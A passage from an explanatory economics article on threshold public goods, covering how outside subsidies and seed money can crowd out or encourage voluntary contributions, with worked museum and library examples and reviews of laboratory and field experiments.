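|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | three are not enough | – | stays shut | 2.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.27 | opens | 3.27 |
| 4 | 3 | 4.36 | opens | 4.36 |
| 4.4 | 3 | 4.8 | opens | 4.8 |
| 4.5 | 2 | 3.27 | stays shut | 4.5 |
| 6 | 2 | 4.36 | stays shut | 6 |
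| 9 | 1 | 3.27 | stays shut | 9 |

Residents with collections worth 4.6 units each would be better off if moths reduced the value of each collection to 4.4, because the museum could then open and each resident would end up with 4.8. A tax that took the same amount would also help them, even if the government wasted the money.

A foundation whose donation causes the museum to close can sometimes reopen it by donating more, but greater wealth among contributors never reopens it. When only two people give, each gets back 8/11 of their gift, whatever its size, so giving pays only if at least three people do it. Once contributors' wealth exceeds 4.5, the museum never needs three givers.

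The harm from a subsidy fades in large groups, but this problem does not. Suppose 100 identical residents share the same combined benefit of 12/11 per unit. At least 92 of them must give for each giver to get back at least what they gave. The museum needs that many givers only if the residents together own less than about 1.1 times the threshold. For three residents, the limit is 1.5 times.

### When some members are richer than others

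Chen and colleagues prove that a member whose endowment is at least τ never gives in equilibrium. Her gift alone would make the project succeed, so nobody else would be pivotal and she would be the only giver. She would get back less than she gave, because her reward level is below 1. A resident with a collection worth 9 units could open the museum on her own, but her benefit would be only 3.27.

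A member can also be too rich to join when her endowment is below the threshold. In another of their examples, the threshold is 10 units. Three people own 2 units each and have a reward level of 0.2, while a fourth owns 9 units and has a reward level of 0.5. The first three own only 6 units in total, so the project can't reach the threshold without the fourth. But even if everyone gave everything, total funding would be 15 units, and she would get back only 7.5 for giving 9. The project therefore fails, even though the group owns 5 units more than the threshold.

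If the fourth member owned only 5 units, the project could succeed. All four gifts would total 11 units, so she would get 5.5 for her 5, and each of the others would get 2.2 for their 2. Everyone giving is an equilibrium if her endowment is at least 4 and less than 6. At 6, the project could succeed without one of the small gifts, but she would then get back only 5 for her 6.

People with different endowments may also be able to cooperate only with others who have the same endowment. In Chen and colleagues' example of 15 people, six owners of 2 units can fund the project, and so can three owners of 5, but no mixed group is an equilibrium. Owners of 2 give only if total contributions stay below 14 units, while owners of 5 give only if the total is at least 14.3. For example, two owners of 5 and one owner of 2 would exactly reach the threshold of 12, but each owner of 5 would get only 4.2,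 less than the 5 they gave.

Chen and colleagues call this social assortment. It depends on the exact numbers. If the large owners had 4.5 units instead of 5, two of them could contribute along with two small owners. The total would be 13 units, and everyone would get 4.55.

Unequal endowments also make it harder to work out whether a group can cooperate. When members are identical, it is enough to check each possible number of givers, but when endowments differ, the answer can depend on exactly who gives. Chen and colleagues prove that deciding whether a cooperative equilibrium exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Their proof uses specially built games in which the givers' endowments must add up to an exact total.

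The problem is much easier if the endowments are similar enough that the project always needs the same number of contributors. One starts with that many of the richest members, drops anyone whose contribution the total would not repay, and adds the next richest instead. The process ends when the total repays everyone in the group or nobody is left to add. If all members have the same reward level, the richest are dropped first.

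### If a rich member could give part

All these results depend on gifts growing with wealth, which happens here because each member must give everything or nothing. If residents could give part of a collection, gifts of 3 units each would open the museum no matter how rich they were, and residents with 4.5 units each would end up with 4.77.

Partial gifts would also solve the problem of the member who owns 9 units. If she gave 4.5 units and the other three gave the remaining 5.5 in equal shares, the project would just reach its threshold of 10. She would end up with 9.5 units and the others with about 2.17 each, so all four would gain.

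The model therefore has little bearing on rich donors who give money, since they can choose the amount. It fits better when a donor's wealth is a single indivisible item, such as a valuable painting.

### Experiments with richer and poorer groups

In most experiments on wealth in threshold games, people can give any part of their endowment and receive a fixed reward if the group reaches the threshold. These experiments cannot reproduce the museum's failure, but they can show whether people cooperate less when the group has more to spare.

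Alberti and Cartwright (2010), in *Does the Endowment of Contributors Make a Difference in Threshold Public Games?*, put 120 students into groups of five, which played the same game for 25 rounds with a refund if they fell short. In three of the five conditions, only the endowment differed:

| Endowment | Threshold | Reward to each member | Success, all rounds | Success, last five rounds | Average distance of total from threshold |
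|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 125 | 50 | 65% | 72% | 6.5 |
| 55 | 125 | 50 | 50% | 35% | 15.2 |
| 70 | 125 | 50 | 60% | 72% | 10.2 |
| 55 | 250 | 100 | 71% | 76% | 6.0 |
| 55 | 50 | 20 | 70% | 72% | 4.9 |

In the first three rows, the students in the middle did worst. With 30 tokens each, the group needed everyone to contribute, because any four members could raise at most 120. With 55 tokens each, three people could cover the cost and still gain from it, so the other two could hope to free ride. This was the only condition in which students commonly gave nothing. *Is it easier to provide a threshold public good* (2015), a blog post about the study, suggests that poor groups have nothing to disagree about, and that the cost is too small for rich groups to bother disagreeing over.

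The drop in success as wealth rose from 30 to 55 tokens resembles what happens to the museum at 4.5 units, since extra wealth makes individual givers less necessary. But five gifts of 25 tokens were still an equilibrium, so the groups failed to reach a good outcome that was available to them, whereas the museum's residents have no such outcome. The recovery at 70 tokens has no counterpart in the museum model. Equilibrium theory would not predict it here either, because nobody gains by giving more than the 50-token reward, so the successful equilibria are the same at 55 and 70 tokens.

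Each condition had only four or five groups, and the evidence on success rates is weak. The published version, *Does the endowment of contributors make a difference in threshold public-good games?* (2015), describes it as "more mixed" than the finding that totals vary most at the middle endowment. Alberti, Cartwright and Cartwright (2021), in *Predicting Efficiency in Threshold Public Good Games*, report results from a larger set of six to nine groups per condition, some of which played without a refund:

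| Endowment (threshold 125) | Success with a refund | Success without a refund |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 61% | 16% |
| 55 | 55% | 50% |
| 70 | 65% | 61% |

With a refund, the middle groups still did worst, though only by a few points. Without a refund, which is the rule in Chen and colleagues' model, richer groups did better at every step. Cartwright and Stepanova (2015), in *The consequences of a refund in threshold public good games*, likewise find that a refund improves results only if endowments are small relative to the threshold. Poor contributors must risk nearly everything, and without a refund many groups drift towards giving nothing.

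In the museum example, residents can cooperate in theory only if they together own between 1 and 1.5 times the threshold. The groups that succeeded just 16 percent of the time owned 1.2 times the threshold. From simulations of how people adjust their gifts, Alberti and colleagues estimate that a refund makes a real difference when a group owns up to about 1.6 times the threshold, though they do not treat this figure as definitive. So without a refund, real groups may seldom cooperate even in the range where the model allows it.

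Earlier experiments suggested that wealth helps, if anything. A 2000 meta-analysis by Croson and Marks found that groups with more money relative to the threshold succeeded more often, but, as Alberti and Cartwright report, the effect was not statistically significant. Alberti and Cartwright compared 23 sets of results from six papers and found a clearer benefit. Success rose by 6 to 10 percentage points each time the group's wealth increased by an amount equal to the threshold. But none of the six papers varied the endowment. The ratio of wealth to threshold changed within a paper only because the threshold did, so these results are at best indirect evidence about wealth.

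A 1989 experiment by Isaac and colleagues, which Cadsby and Maynes describe, is closer to the museum because the benefit grew with total funding. Once contributions reached the minimum, each of four people received 0.3 tokens for every token in the common fund. Adding a refund greatly improved success when the minimum was 216 tokens, and even more when it was 248, the highest level. A higher minimum has much the same effect as lower endowments, so the result fits the idea that groups cooperate better when they have less to spare. However, Cadsby and Maynes point out that the gain from just reaching the minimum also rose, from 5.4 tokens per person at the lowest minimum to 12.4 at the highest, which may explain the result.

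### Experiments with unequal groups

Amnon Rapoport studied unequal resources in 1988, but Chen and colleagues note that the rewards in his study depended only on whether the project succeeded. This removes the reason a large owner in their model may refuse to join a small project. In *Incremental contribution in step-level public goods games with asymmetric players* (1993), a later experiment where members could give part of their endowments, Rapoport and Ramzi Suleiman found that unequal groups succeeded less often than equal ones, and that the effect of inequality depended on the threshold. Rich and poor members gave the same share of their endowments, so the rich did not hold back as they do in Chen and colleagues' model.

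In *Pro-Rich and Progressive*, Corazzini, Cotton and colleagues study a different problem, in which a group must choose among several threshold projects. Groups with unequal endowments tended to choose the project their richest member preferred and to fund it successfully.

A much larger experiment also found that inequality makes success less likely. In *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026) had 554 people play threshold games in pairs for 20 rounds. In the simplest versions, the players had either 24 tokens each or 36 and 12, and both received 20 tokens if they contributed at least 24 in total. They could contribute any whole number of tokens and got no refund. Pairs with unequal endowments succeeded significantly less often, especially in the first few rounds. This was also true in versions where one player's tokens counted three times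 as much as the other's.

The researchers suggest that unequal players may disagree about what is fair. The richer player may want each to contribute 12 tokens, which is all the poorer player has. The poorer player may prefer that each contribute half of their own tokens, 18 from the richer player and 6 from the poorer. Both divisions are equilibria, so the difficulty is agreeing on one.

Neither division would have been possible if players had been limited to giving all or none of their tokens. Even in the equal pairs, each player would have had to give 24 tokens for a reward of 20, so neither would have given. Players could in fact give part of their tokens, and the most common outcome in these pairs was for each to give 12.

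## Does the standard theory of crowding out predict a fall in total funding?

When the foundation gave the museum 2 units, the residents withdrew 12. This cannot happen in the standard economic theory of crowding out, which deals with public goods that have no threshold. In that theory, an external subsidy reduces gifts by less than the amount of the subsidy, so total funding rises, though sometimes by almost nothing.

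Peter Warr and Russell Roberts worked on the theory in the early 1980s, and Bergstrom, Blume and Varian gave it its usual form in *On the private provision of public goods* (1986). People divide their income between themselves and a public good that every extra coin improves. A village library could be such a good, since each coin buys more books. Suppose three households have 120 coins each and can give any amount. If a household keeps *x* coins and the library's total funding is *F*, the household's well-being is

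$$x^{1-\alpha}F^{\alpha}.$$

The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how much a household cares about the library. If α is 0.5, a household gains by giving a little more as long as it has more coins left than the library has in total. In equilibrium, each household gives 30 coins and keeps 90, and the library also has 90.

All three households would be better off if each gave 60. They stop at 30 because each counts only its own use of the extra books.

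### A grant that the givers pay for

Suppose the government taxes each of the three households 10 coins and gives the 30 coins to the library. Each household then cuts its gift from 30 coins to 20. Each household still has 90 coins left, and the library still receives 90 coins in total.

To see why, suppose two of the three households have cut their gifts by exactly what they pay in tax. The library still gets 60 coins from them. The third household's tax also goes to the library, so that household can still choose any outcome it could before, except those in which it pays less than 10 coins. It chose to pay 30 when it could pay any amount, so it now adds a gift of 20 to its tax. Lancaster (1996), in *Mixing Government with Voluntaryism*, proves the general result in much the same way. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian also show that the model has no other equilibrium.

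Economists call this the neutrality result. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020) explain in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* that it also holds when income moves from one giver to another. If the three households had 140, 120 and 100 coins, they would give 50, 30 and 10, and each would again have 90 left.

The result holds only if everyone who pays the tax was already giving at least the amount of the tax. With a tax of 60 coins per household, gifts stop and the library gets 180 coins, the amount the households would have chosen together.

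It also fails if the tax falls on people who do not give. Suppose a fourth household has only 60 coins and gives nothing, because the library already has more than 60. If the government takes 20 coins from this household for the library, the three richer households each give 5 coins less, so the library gains only 5 coins.

The government can reduce the library's funding in this model by making the givers poorer, but that isn't a subsidy to the library. If it takes 8 coins from each giver and gives all 24 to the fourth household, the library's total falls from 90 coins to 84, and the fourth household still gives nothing.

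### Money from outside the group

The neutrality result does not directly cover an external subsidy, because the households do not pay for it. But suppose the outsider divided the money among the households, and the government then taxed it away and gave it to the library. By the neutrality result, the tax would make no difference as long as everyone still gave. A subsidy to the library therefore has the same effect as a cash gift to the households that fund it, who would spend some of the gift on the library and keep the rest.

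For *n* identical households with income *w*, the exact amounts follow from two equations. Each household gives until *x*/*F* equals (1 − α)/α, and everything the households keep plus everything the library has must equal their income plus the subsidy, so *nx* + *F* = *nw* + δ. Together these give

$$F=\frac{\alpha\,(nw+\delta)}{n(1-\alpha)+\alpha}.$$

One more coin from outside therefore raises the total by

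$$\frac{\alpha}{n(1-\alpha)+\alpha}.$$

With three households and α = 0.5, each coin of subsidy raises total funding by 0.25 coins. A subsidy of 20 coins raises the library's total from 90 coins to 95, while gifts fall from 90 to 75.

With 100 households, gifts to the library total only about 119 coins, although all the households would be better off if each gave 60. An outside subsidy of 100 coins raises the total by about one coin, or 0.01 coins per coin of subsidy. Once the subsidy reaches 120 coins, the households stop giving, and each further coin of subsidy raises the total by a full coin.

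Even in a very large group, though, the total does not fall. If it did, the households would have cut their gifts by more than the subsidy, leaving them with more money and a smaller library, so they would want to give more. Lancaster proves that the total does not fall for any group of identical givers, assuming that people want more of the public good as they get richer. Without that assumption, the total could fall. This might happen with a bus service, if villagers who could afford to drive would rather do so.

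### The pleasure of giving

These predictions fit actual charity badly. *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (Andreoni, 1988) shows that in the standard model, the share of people who give shrinks towards zero as the population grows. Yet surveys that *Differentiated Public Goods* (Chung, 2024) cites from Andreoni's paper found that more than 85 percent of American households gave to charity. Econometric studies of the time found that a dollar of government money displaced only 5 to 28 cents of gifts.

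In papers published in 1989 and 1990, Andreoni proposed that people also enjoy the act of giving, an effect known as warm glow. In the library example, ranking outcomes by the formula for well-being with α = 0.5 is the same as ranking them by *x* times *F*. A warm glow adds a factor for the household's own gift, *g*:

$$x\,F\,g^{1/6}.$$

The power of 1/6 is an arbitrary choice that makes the glow matter much less than the library. Each household now gives 40 coins instead of 30, and the library has 120. The next table shows what happens if the library gets an extra 20 coins, either from a tax on the three givers or from an outsider.

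| Who pays the extra 20 coins | Change in gifts, no warm glow | Change in total, no warm glow | Change in gifts, warm glow | Change in total, warm glow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three givers, equally | −20 | 0 | −15 | +5 |
| An outsider | −15 | +5 | −8.4 | +11.6 |

When people get a warm glow from their own gifts, crowding out is partial even if they pay for the grant themselves. Andreoni (1990) explains in *Impure altruism and donations to public goods* that such people don't regard somebody else's gift as a perfect substitute for their own. They still prefer to give some of the money themselves, even though the library can buy the same books with either gift.

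Lancaster points out that this works only if the glow from an extra coin shrinks as the gift grows. If every coin brought the same glow, a tax on givers would still displace gifts one for one, and the givers would be worse off because they would lose the pleasure of giving.

There is good experimental evidence that people value giving for its own sake. Andreoni and Payne (2013), in *Charitable Giving*, describe a 2008 experiment by Crumpler and Grossman in which a participant's gift to charity reduced the experimenters' donation by the same amount. Gifts therefore did not increase the total the charity received, but 57 percent of participants still gave. The result does not explain why people enjoy giving. Andreoni and Payne call this enjoyment, or warm glow, "something of a black box" that could include sympathy, guilt or a wish for approval.

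The collapse happens only if residents get almost no warm glow, the satisfaction of giving itself. After the foundation gives 2 units, a resident who gives when one other resident does so loses 0.36 units. A glow worth slightly more than that, about 9 percent of the value of her collection, would make two residents giving an equilibrium, and the museum would open with 10 units. A glow worth 0.73 units would prevent the collapse after a donation of any size.

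Partial crowding out has explanations other than warm glow. Chung argues that the standard model exaggerates free riding because it treats all charity as one public good. If I give to animal protection and my neighbour gives to a theatre, neither of us can leave our favourite cause to the other. In Chung's model, government money sometimes even increases private gifts.

### What a threshold changes

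Outside money can replace gifts whether or not a project has a threshold. In the village that wanted a well, a subsidy of 200 coins displaced 200 coins of gifts. The standard theory predicts that total funding will not fall, but this is not guaranteed when a project has a threshold.

That assurance depends on somebody wanting to make up any shortfall. If gifts to the library fell too far, any household could gain by giving a few more coins. But a single resident's gift is not enough to open the subsidized museum, so gifts to it do not recover.

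The threshold alone is not enough to make total funding fall. If the museum's residents could give part of a collection, their gifts would not need to fall by more than the subsidy. In Andreoni's 1998 model of fundraising, outside money can even lead people to start giving when there is a threshold.

The two kinds of project also differ less if nobody knows where the threshold is, because each extra coin then makes success a little more likely, much as it would make a library a little better. *Private Information in the BBV Model of Public Goods* (BBV stands for Bergstrom, Blume and Varian) finds conditions under which a model with an uncertain threshold matches the standard one.

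### Other theories in which help backfires

Lancaster concludes that when a government tries to supplement voluntary gifts, it either changes nothing or does harm. By harm, Lancaster means a loss of well-being, not a fall in total funding, which is the museum's problem. For example, givers may lose their warm glow, or people who did not want to give may have to pay a tax.

Lancaster is also mistaken about one of his cases. He argues that if the government refunds part of each gift, and people overlook that this money could have gone to the public good, they give more but end up worse off. By his own formula, they end up better off at most refund rates. Suppose the government refunds half of each gift to the library and finances this with a tax of 24 coins per household. Households that see no connection between the refund and the tax give 48 coins each and get 24 back. The library then has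 144 coins and each household keeps 72, which every household prefers to the library having 90 and keeping 90 itself. In this example, they would be worse off only if the government refunded more than eight ninths of each gift.

In theories of social norms, by contrast, a subsidy can reduce total funding. Rege (2004), in *Social Norms and Private Provision of Public Goods*, models people who want the approval of givers. Since only givers approve of giving, there are two stable outcomes, one in which everybody gives and one in which nobody does. Nyborg and Rege (2001), in *Does Public Policy Crowd Out Private Contributions to Public Goods?*, explain that government money can move a society from the first outcome to the second, which may reduce gifts by more than the government contributes.

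Suppose 100 households each give 30 coins to a library. Each gift buys books worth 10 coins to the household that gives it, so giving has a net cost of 20 coins. Giving also earns approval, which is worth 22 coins if everybody gives and less if fewer do. The government then adds 500 coins. Extra books become less useful, and the books a household buys with its gift are worth only 5 coins to it. The net cost rises to 25 coins, more than the approval is worth. As some households stop giving, approval becomes worth less to the rest, until nobody gives. The library's total falls from 3,000 coins to 500.

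This collapse requires neither a threshold nor a pivotal giver. It is also harder to undo than the museum's. If the foundation takes back its 2 units, everyone giving is an equilibrium again, and a resident who trusts the other two to give has reason to give too. If the government withdraws its 500 coins, a household that resumes giving gets no approval because nobody else gives, so it does better to keep its money as long as its gift would buy books worth less than 30 coins to it. A larger donation can also bring back some of the museum's givers, whereas a larger grant to the library only makes giving less worthwhile.

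In Robert Sugden's 1984 theory of reciprocity, which Nyborg and Rege also discuss, people feel obliged to give as much as the least generous of the others, as long as this is no more than they would like everyone to give. For the three library households in the first example, that ideal is 60 coins each. If an outsider adds 20 coins, the ideal falls to about 57, and if everyone gives that much, the library's total rises from 180 coins to 190. So this sense of duty does not by itself make the total fall. But Nyborg and Rege suggest that people may take substantial government funding as a sign that the good is no longer their responsibility, and their ideal could then fall much further.

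Brekke, Kverndokk and Nyborg predict something similar for a fee on people who skip voluntary community work. The fee may make people feel free to stay at home if they think it is enough to hire professionals, but not if they regard it as merely symbolic. In the museum example, by contrast, a sense of duty plays no part, and residents stop giving because their unchanged preferences now lead to a different choice.

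In Bruno Frey's theory of motivation crowding, people who would have done something anyway may lose their motivation if a payment or rule makes them feel controlled, and this loss can outweigh the effect of the incentive. The theory is harder to apply to a fixed subsidy, which does not pay anyone for giving. Nyborg and Rege also object that people may see the same payment as either control or recognition of their efforts, so the theory does not show which policies will do harm.

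A promise of outside money can also reduce giving. In an experiment on a threshold project, Hall finds in *Crowding Out in Public Goods with a Provision Point Technology* that people give less if the government will use taxes to provide the good when voluntary funding fails, because they will get the good anyway. The museum's residents have no such fallback, and their museum stays shut.

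## When does early outside money raise contributions instead?

The foundation's donation of 2 units harms the museum only if the residents would otherwise have given. If they would not, a larger donation could lead them to give. Fundraisers rely on this idea when they announce seed money before asking the public for the rest. *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving* (List and Lucking-Reiley, 2002) quotes a manual that advises against opening a campaign to the public until donors have pledged 40 to 50 percent of the goal. *Toward a Theory of Charitable Fund-Raising* (Andreoni, 1998) explains why this might work.

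### A remainder small enough for one person

In Andreoni's model, a project goes ahead only if contributions reach a threshold. People can give any amount, and money beyond the threshold still improves the project. If nobody would find it worthwhile to pay the whole threshold alone, there is an equilibrium in which nobody gives. There can also be one in which many people give and the project goes ahead.

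A seed reduces the amount left to raise. Once one person would rather pay the remainder than go without the project, zero giving is no longer an equilibrium, because she would gain by paying it. She need not pay all of it, since others also have reason to give once the project is going ahead. The smallest seed that has this effect is called the minimum seed. Andreoni writes it as τ, but Chen and colleagues use τ for the threshold.

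Andreoni gives an example with 100 people who each have an income of 100. His figures fit a formula much like the one for the village library. If a person keeps *x* and the project's total funding is *F*, her well-being is

$$x\,(F+200)^3,$$

where *F* counts as zero if the project misses its threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 50. A person who paid all of it herself would halve what she keeps and raise the second factor from 200³ to 250³, or 1.95 times. Half of 1.95 is slightly less than 1, so she would be slightly worse off and does not pay. But if the government taxes the whole group a total of about 1.2 and puts the money into the project, the remainder falls to 48.8 and paying it becomes just worthwhile for her. Once the project crosses its threshold, people keep giving until the total reaches about 97, of which nearly 96 is voluntary.

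If the threshold is 200, the seed has to be much larger. Reaching the threshold multiplies the second factor by eight, so a person would give up at most seven eighths of her after-tax income to complete the project. That is about 86.5, so taxes have to supply the other 113.5. Nobody wants to fund the project beyond 200, so gifts come to only 0.76 units per unit of tax.

Even that figure holds only if nobody would have given otherwise. Without any tax, there was also an equilibrium in which everyone gave 2 and the project was fully funded. If people would have reached that equilibrium on their own, the government's 113.5 just replaces 113.5 of gifts. A seed this large removes the risk that the project fails, but it does not necessarily increase donations.

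### Two units or eight for the museum

In the same museum example, a donation of 2 units eliminates the equilibrium in which everyone gives, but a donation of 8 eliminates the one in which nobody gives. With 8 units donated, the museum needs only 1 more, and a resident who gives her collection while the others keep theirs brings the total to 12. She gets back 4.36 units for a collection worth 4, so she gains by giving alone.

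Once one resident gives, a second gift is not worthwhile, because each of the others ends up with 8.36 units if she keeps her collection and only 5.82 if she adds it. The museum therefore opens with the foundation's 8 units and one collection. Gifts have risen from 0 to 4 if nobody was giving before, but have fallen from 12 to 4 if everybody was. In the second case, the foundation has spent 8 units on a museum that is no larger than before.

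The residents still have to settle who gives. A resident gains 0.36 by giving if neither of the others does, but loses 2.55 if at least one does. She will give only if she is at least 87.5 percent sure that neither of the others will. In the equilibrium where all three give with the same probability, that probability is about 6.5 percent, and the museum opens about 18 percent of the time. So even seed money that rules out the no-gifts equilibrium can leave the project likely to fail.

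This is less of a problem if residents can give part of a collection. They could supply the missing unit with a third of a unit each. The possible outcomes for both kinds of gift are as follows, leaving aside those in which residents choose at random:

| Foundation's donation | Residents give whole collections only | Residents can give any amount |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | three give, or nobody does | gifts total 9, or nobody gives |
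| 2 | nobody gives | gifts total 7, or nobody gives |
| 4 | two give, or nobody does | gifts total 5, or nobody gives |
| 6 | nobody gives | gifts total 3 |
| 8 | one gives | gifts total 1 |

A museum that just reaches 9 units is worth 3.27 to each resident. When residents can give any amount, the minimum seed is therefore 5.73, because a donation of at least that size leaves no more than 3.27 to raise, which one resident would be willing to cover. A donation of 2 units is too small to rule out failure, but it does no harm.

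When residents can give only whole collections, the minimum seed rises to 7 units. In the row for 6 units, the museum is 3 units short, and a resident would be willing to give exactly that much. But if she has to give all 4 units of her collection, she gets back only 3.64, so she keeps the collection.

Andreoni's theory and Chen and colleagues' example are therefore consistent. In both, a seed large enough that somebody would fund the rest of the project alone rules out the no-gifts equilibrium. A smaller seed can destroy the successful equilibrium only if people cannot adjust their gifts to the amount still needed. Neither result shows which equilibrium a group starts in when both exist. Economists study that question with models called global games.

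### When one of the donors goes first

Seed money often comes from a member of the group rather than an outsider. This lead donor also uses the project and may want to leave the cost to others. *Seeds to Succeed* (Bracha, Menietti and Vesterlund, 2009) begins with Hal Varian's 1994 result that, without a threshold, a donor who goes first can give less and rely on later donors to make up for it. The total is then never higher than if everybody had given at once.

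Suppose two households with 120 coins each share a library, and each household's well-being is the number of coins it keeps times the library's total. If they decide at the same time, each gives 40 and the library has 80 coins. If one household goes first and cannot give again, the second cuts its gift by one coin for every two that the first gives. The first household then does best to give nothing, and the second gives 60, so the library has 60 coins instead of 80. As Bracha and colleagues note, this result depends on the first household having only one chance to give.

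A threshold limits this free riding. If the second donor would not pay for the whole project alone, the first has to give enough to make finishing it worthwhile for the second. She has no reason to give more than that, so her gift may still be small.

Bracha and colleagues tested this with 224 students at the University of Pittsburgh. Students played 14 rounds in pairs, with a new random partner each round, and could each put up to ten units into a shared account. Each unit earned both partners 50 cents, as long as the total met the minimum, if there was one. A student's first three units cost 40 cents each, the next four 70 cents each and the last three $1.10 each. The second student saw the first's contribution before deciding in some sessions but not in others.

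With no minimum, theory predicted that each student would give 3 units whether or not gifts were visible. The average gift was 2.87 units when students could not see their partner's gift and rose to 3.54 when gifts were visible, partly because second movers responded generously to generous first gifts. Varian's free riding did not arise here because even a selfish student would do best by giving 3 units, whatever the partner gave.

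A minimum of 6 units was expected to make showing the first gift more useful. A student who covered the minimum alone would pay $3.30 for a benefit of $3, so there was one equilibrium in which both students gave nothing and another in which each gave 3 units. But students gave more when the first gift was hidden, about 4.1 units on average compared with 3.16 when they could see it. More than 80 percent of pairs reached the minimum either way, and seeing the first gift reduced earnings by about 25 cents per round.

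Bracha and colleagues suggest that many students gave 6 units as insurance. Covering the whole minimum is a student's best choice if she thinks her partner has a 40 to 80 percent chance of giving nothing and will otherwise give 3 units. When the project is cheap, an equilibrium with no gifts may therefore be less of a danger than it looks.

With a minimum of 8 units, the insurance was too expensive. When students could not see their partner's choice, a third of the gifts were zero and only 40 percent of pairs reached the minimum. When the second student could see the first gift, 76 percent of pairs reached the minimum, and earnings rose by about $1.20 per round. Seeing the first gift helped students avoid wasting money on failed projects, but the average gift hardly changed.

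Some students refused to complete the project when they thought their partner's first gift was too small. When the first student gave only 1 unit towards a minimum of 6, as a self-interested person would, she left 5 to her partner, who gave too little to complete the project about 40 percent of the time. When the first student gave 2 units towards a minimum of 8, this happened about 20 percent of the time. People may resent a small early gift less if it comes from an outside funder, who does not benefit from the project in the same way, but the experiment did not test this.

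### Seed money in letters to donors

List and Lucking-Reiley were the first to test seed money in a real campaign. In late 1999 they wrote to 3,000 households in central Florida on behalf of a new environmental policy centre at a university. All the households had incomes above $70,000 and had given to charity before. The researchers divided them at random into six groups of 500 and asked each group to help buy a separate $3,000 computer. The letters named one of three seeds, and half of the groups also had a promise of a refund if gifts fell short. The next table combines the groups with and without a refund:

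| Seed | Left to raise | Households that gave | Average gift | Gifts per computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 (10%) | $2,700 | 3.7% | $15.42 | $291 |
| $1,000 (33%) | $2,000 | 6.4% | $26.12 | $834 |
| $2,000 (67%) | $1,000 | 8.2% | $39.87 | $1,630 |

Gifts rose more than fivefold between the smallest amount of seed money and the largest, even though there was much less left to raise. This is the opposite of crowding out. Only the groups with the most seed money raised enough to buy their computers.

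Raising the seed from $300 to $2,000 brought in $1,339 more in gifts, or about 79 cents for each extra dollar of seed. This is excellent for a funder who cares about the project's total, since the total rises by both the seed and the extra gifts. But if the university had needed to find the seed itself, the extra gifts would not have covered the cost of the larger seed. List and Lucking-Reiley had no group without a seed, and they expect gifts to fall again if the seed comes close to the project's full price.

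The results fit Andreoni's prediction that seed money can help, but they do not fit his explanation very well. His theory predicts a jump from no gifts to a fully funded project. Instead, gifts rose steadily, even in groups that remained far short of the goal. The largest gift in the campaign was $250 and the rest were $100 or less, so it is unlikely that any one household would have paid the $1,000 or more still needed for a computer.

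The results for groups with a refund are even harder to explain. In Bagnoli and Lipman's theory, a refund already rules out the equilibrium with no gifts, so a seed should have no further effect. Yet the largest seed raised $1,396 more than the smallest in groups with a refund, and $1,283 more in groups without one. List and Lucking-Reiley suggest that donors may not know how much others will give, in which case each increase in the seed makes success seem somewhat more likely. Without a refund, the centre would also have used the money for other expenses if a group fell short, so reaching the threshold mattered less than in the theory.

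Verhaert (2010), in *The Role of Database Marketing in Improving Direct Mail Fundraising*, reports a larger experiment that varied both the seed and the goal. Two charities wrote to 25,617 households in December 2008, one to raise money for a children's library and the other for a humanitarian mission in Africa. The letters gave a goal of €3,900 or €11,900 and said that the charity already had none of it, about half or about two thirds. They offered no refund. Within each row of the table, the charities sent similar numbers of letters:

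| Recipients | Goal | Raised with no seed | Raised with a 50% seed | Raised with a 67% seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had never given | €3,900 | €444 | €654 | €551 |
| Had never given | €11,900 | €475 | €730 | €918 |
| Less loyal donors | €3,900 | €2,029 | €2,853 | €2,760 |
| Less loyal donors | €11,900 | €2,661 | €2,588 | €2,631 |
| Most loyal donors | €3,900 | €7,963 | €6,296 | €7,001 |
| Most loyal donors | €11,900 | €5,990 | €7,672 | €7,083 |

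Verhaert and Van den Poel (2012), in *The Role of Seed Money and Threshold Size in Optimizing Fundraising Campaigns*, conclude that seed money increases donations from new and less loyal donors whatever the goal. The sums raised do not quite support this. When the goal was €11,900, less loyal donors gave about the same with and without a seed, because the seed slightly raised the share who responded to letters but lowered their average gift.

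A seed increased gifts from the most loyal donors when the goal was higher, but reduced them when it was lower. Verhaert suggests that loyal donors may feel less needed when a charity already has most of a small sum. This resembles what happens to the museum's residents, except that the gifts fell by less than the seed. A seed of €1,900 went with a drop of about €1,700, so this was crowding out but not a collapse. The evidence is thin, since the seed's effect on loyal donors' response rate differed between the two goals by an amount that was barely statistically significant at the usual threshold.

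Overall, the effects were much smaller than in Florida. With the higher goal, a seed of €5,900 raised recipients' total gifts by about €1,900, and a seed of €8,000 raised them by about €1,500. With the lower goal, total gifts fell slightly.

### A seed as a sign of quality

Verhaert's experiment suggests a different reason why seeds work. Some letters asked for all of a €3,900 goal, while others asked for the last €3,900 of a €11,900 goal. The second letter nearly doubled the response rate among people who had never given, from 0.88 to 1.65 percent. Average gifts were only about €25 to €39, so probably few recipients were thinking of paying the remaining €3,900 themselves. They may have liked the larger project better, or taken the earlier money as a sign that the charity was worth supporting.

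Lise Vesterlund developed the second idea into a theory. In her model, later donors do not know whether a charity is good, but they can infer it from an early donor's gift. Bracha and colleagues explain that to convince them, the early donor has to give more than would be necessary if everyone already knew the charity was good. Having to give more also counteracts the temptation to give little and leave the rest to others.

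Signalling fits the Florida results better than Andreoni's theory in one respect. Donors cannot judge the centre's quality from a refund offer, so a seed can matter whether or not refunds are offered. Vesterlund's simple model has only good and bad charities, so it does not predict a steady rise in gifts either, but List and Lucking-Reiley think a version with more levels of quality might. They also consider whether donors use the seed as a guide to how much they ought to give. The effect of this is less clear, since donors could equally infer from a large seed that their fair share of the remainder is small.

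Evidence from crowdfunding also favours signalling. *Mind the Gap* (2015) finds points in two crowdfunding datasets where giving changes significantly, which separate early gifts from later ones. An increase after such a point suggests that people now value the project more. The signal seems to depend on the number of early donors and the average size of their gifts relative to the goal. However, the data come from ordinary campaigns, where a good project may attract both early and later gifts without the early ones causing the later ones.

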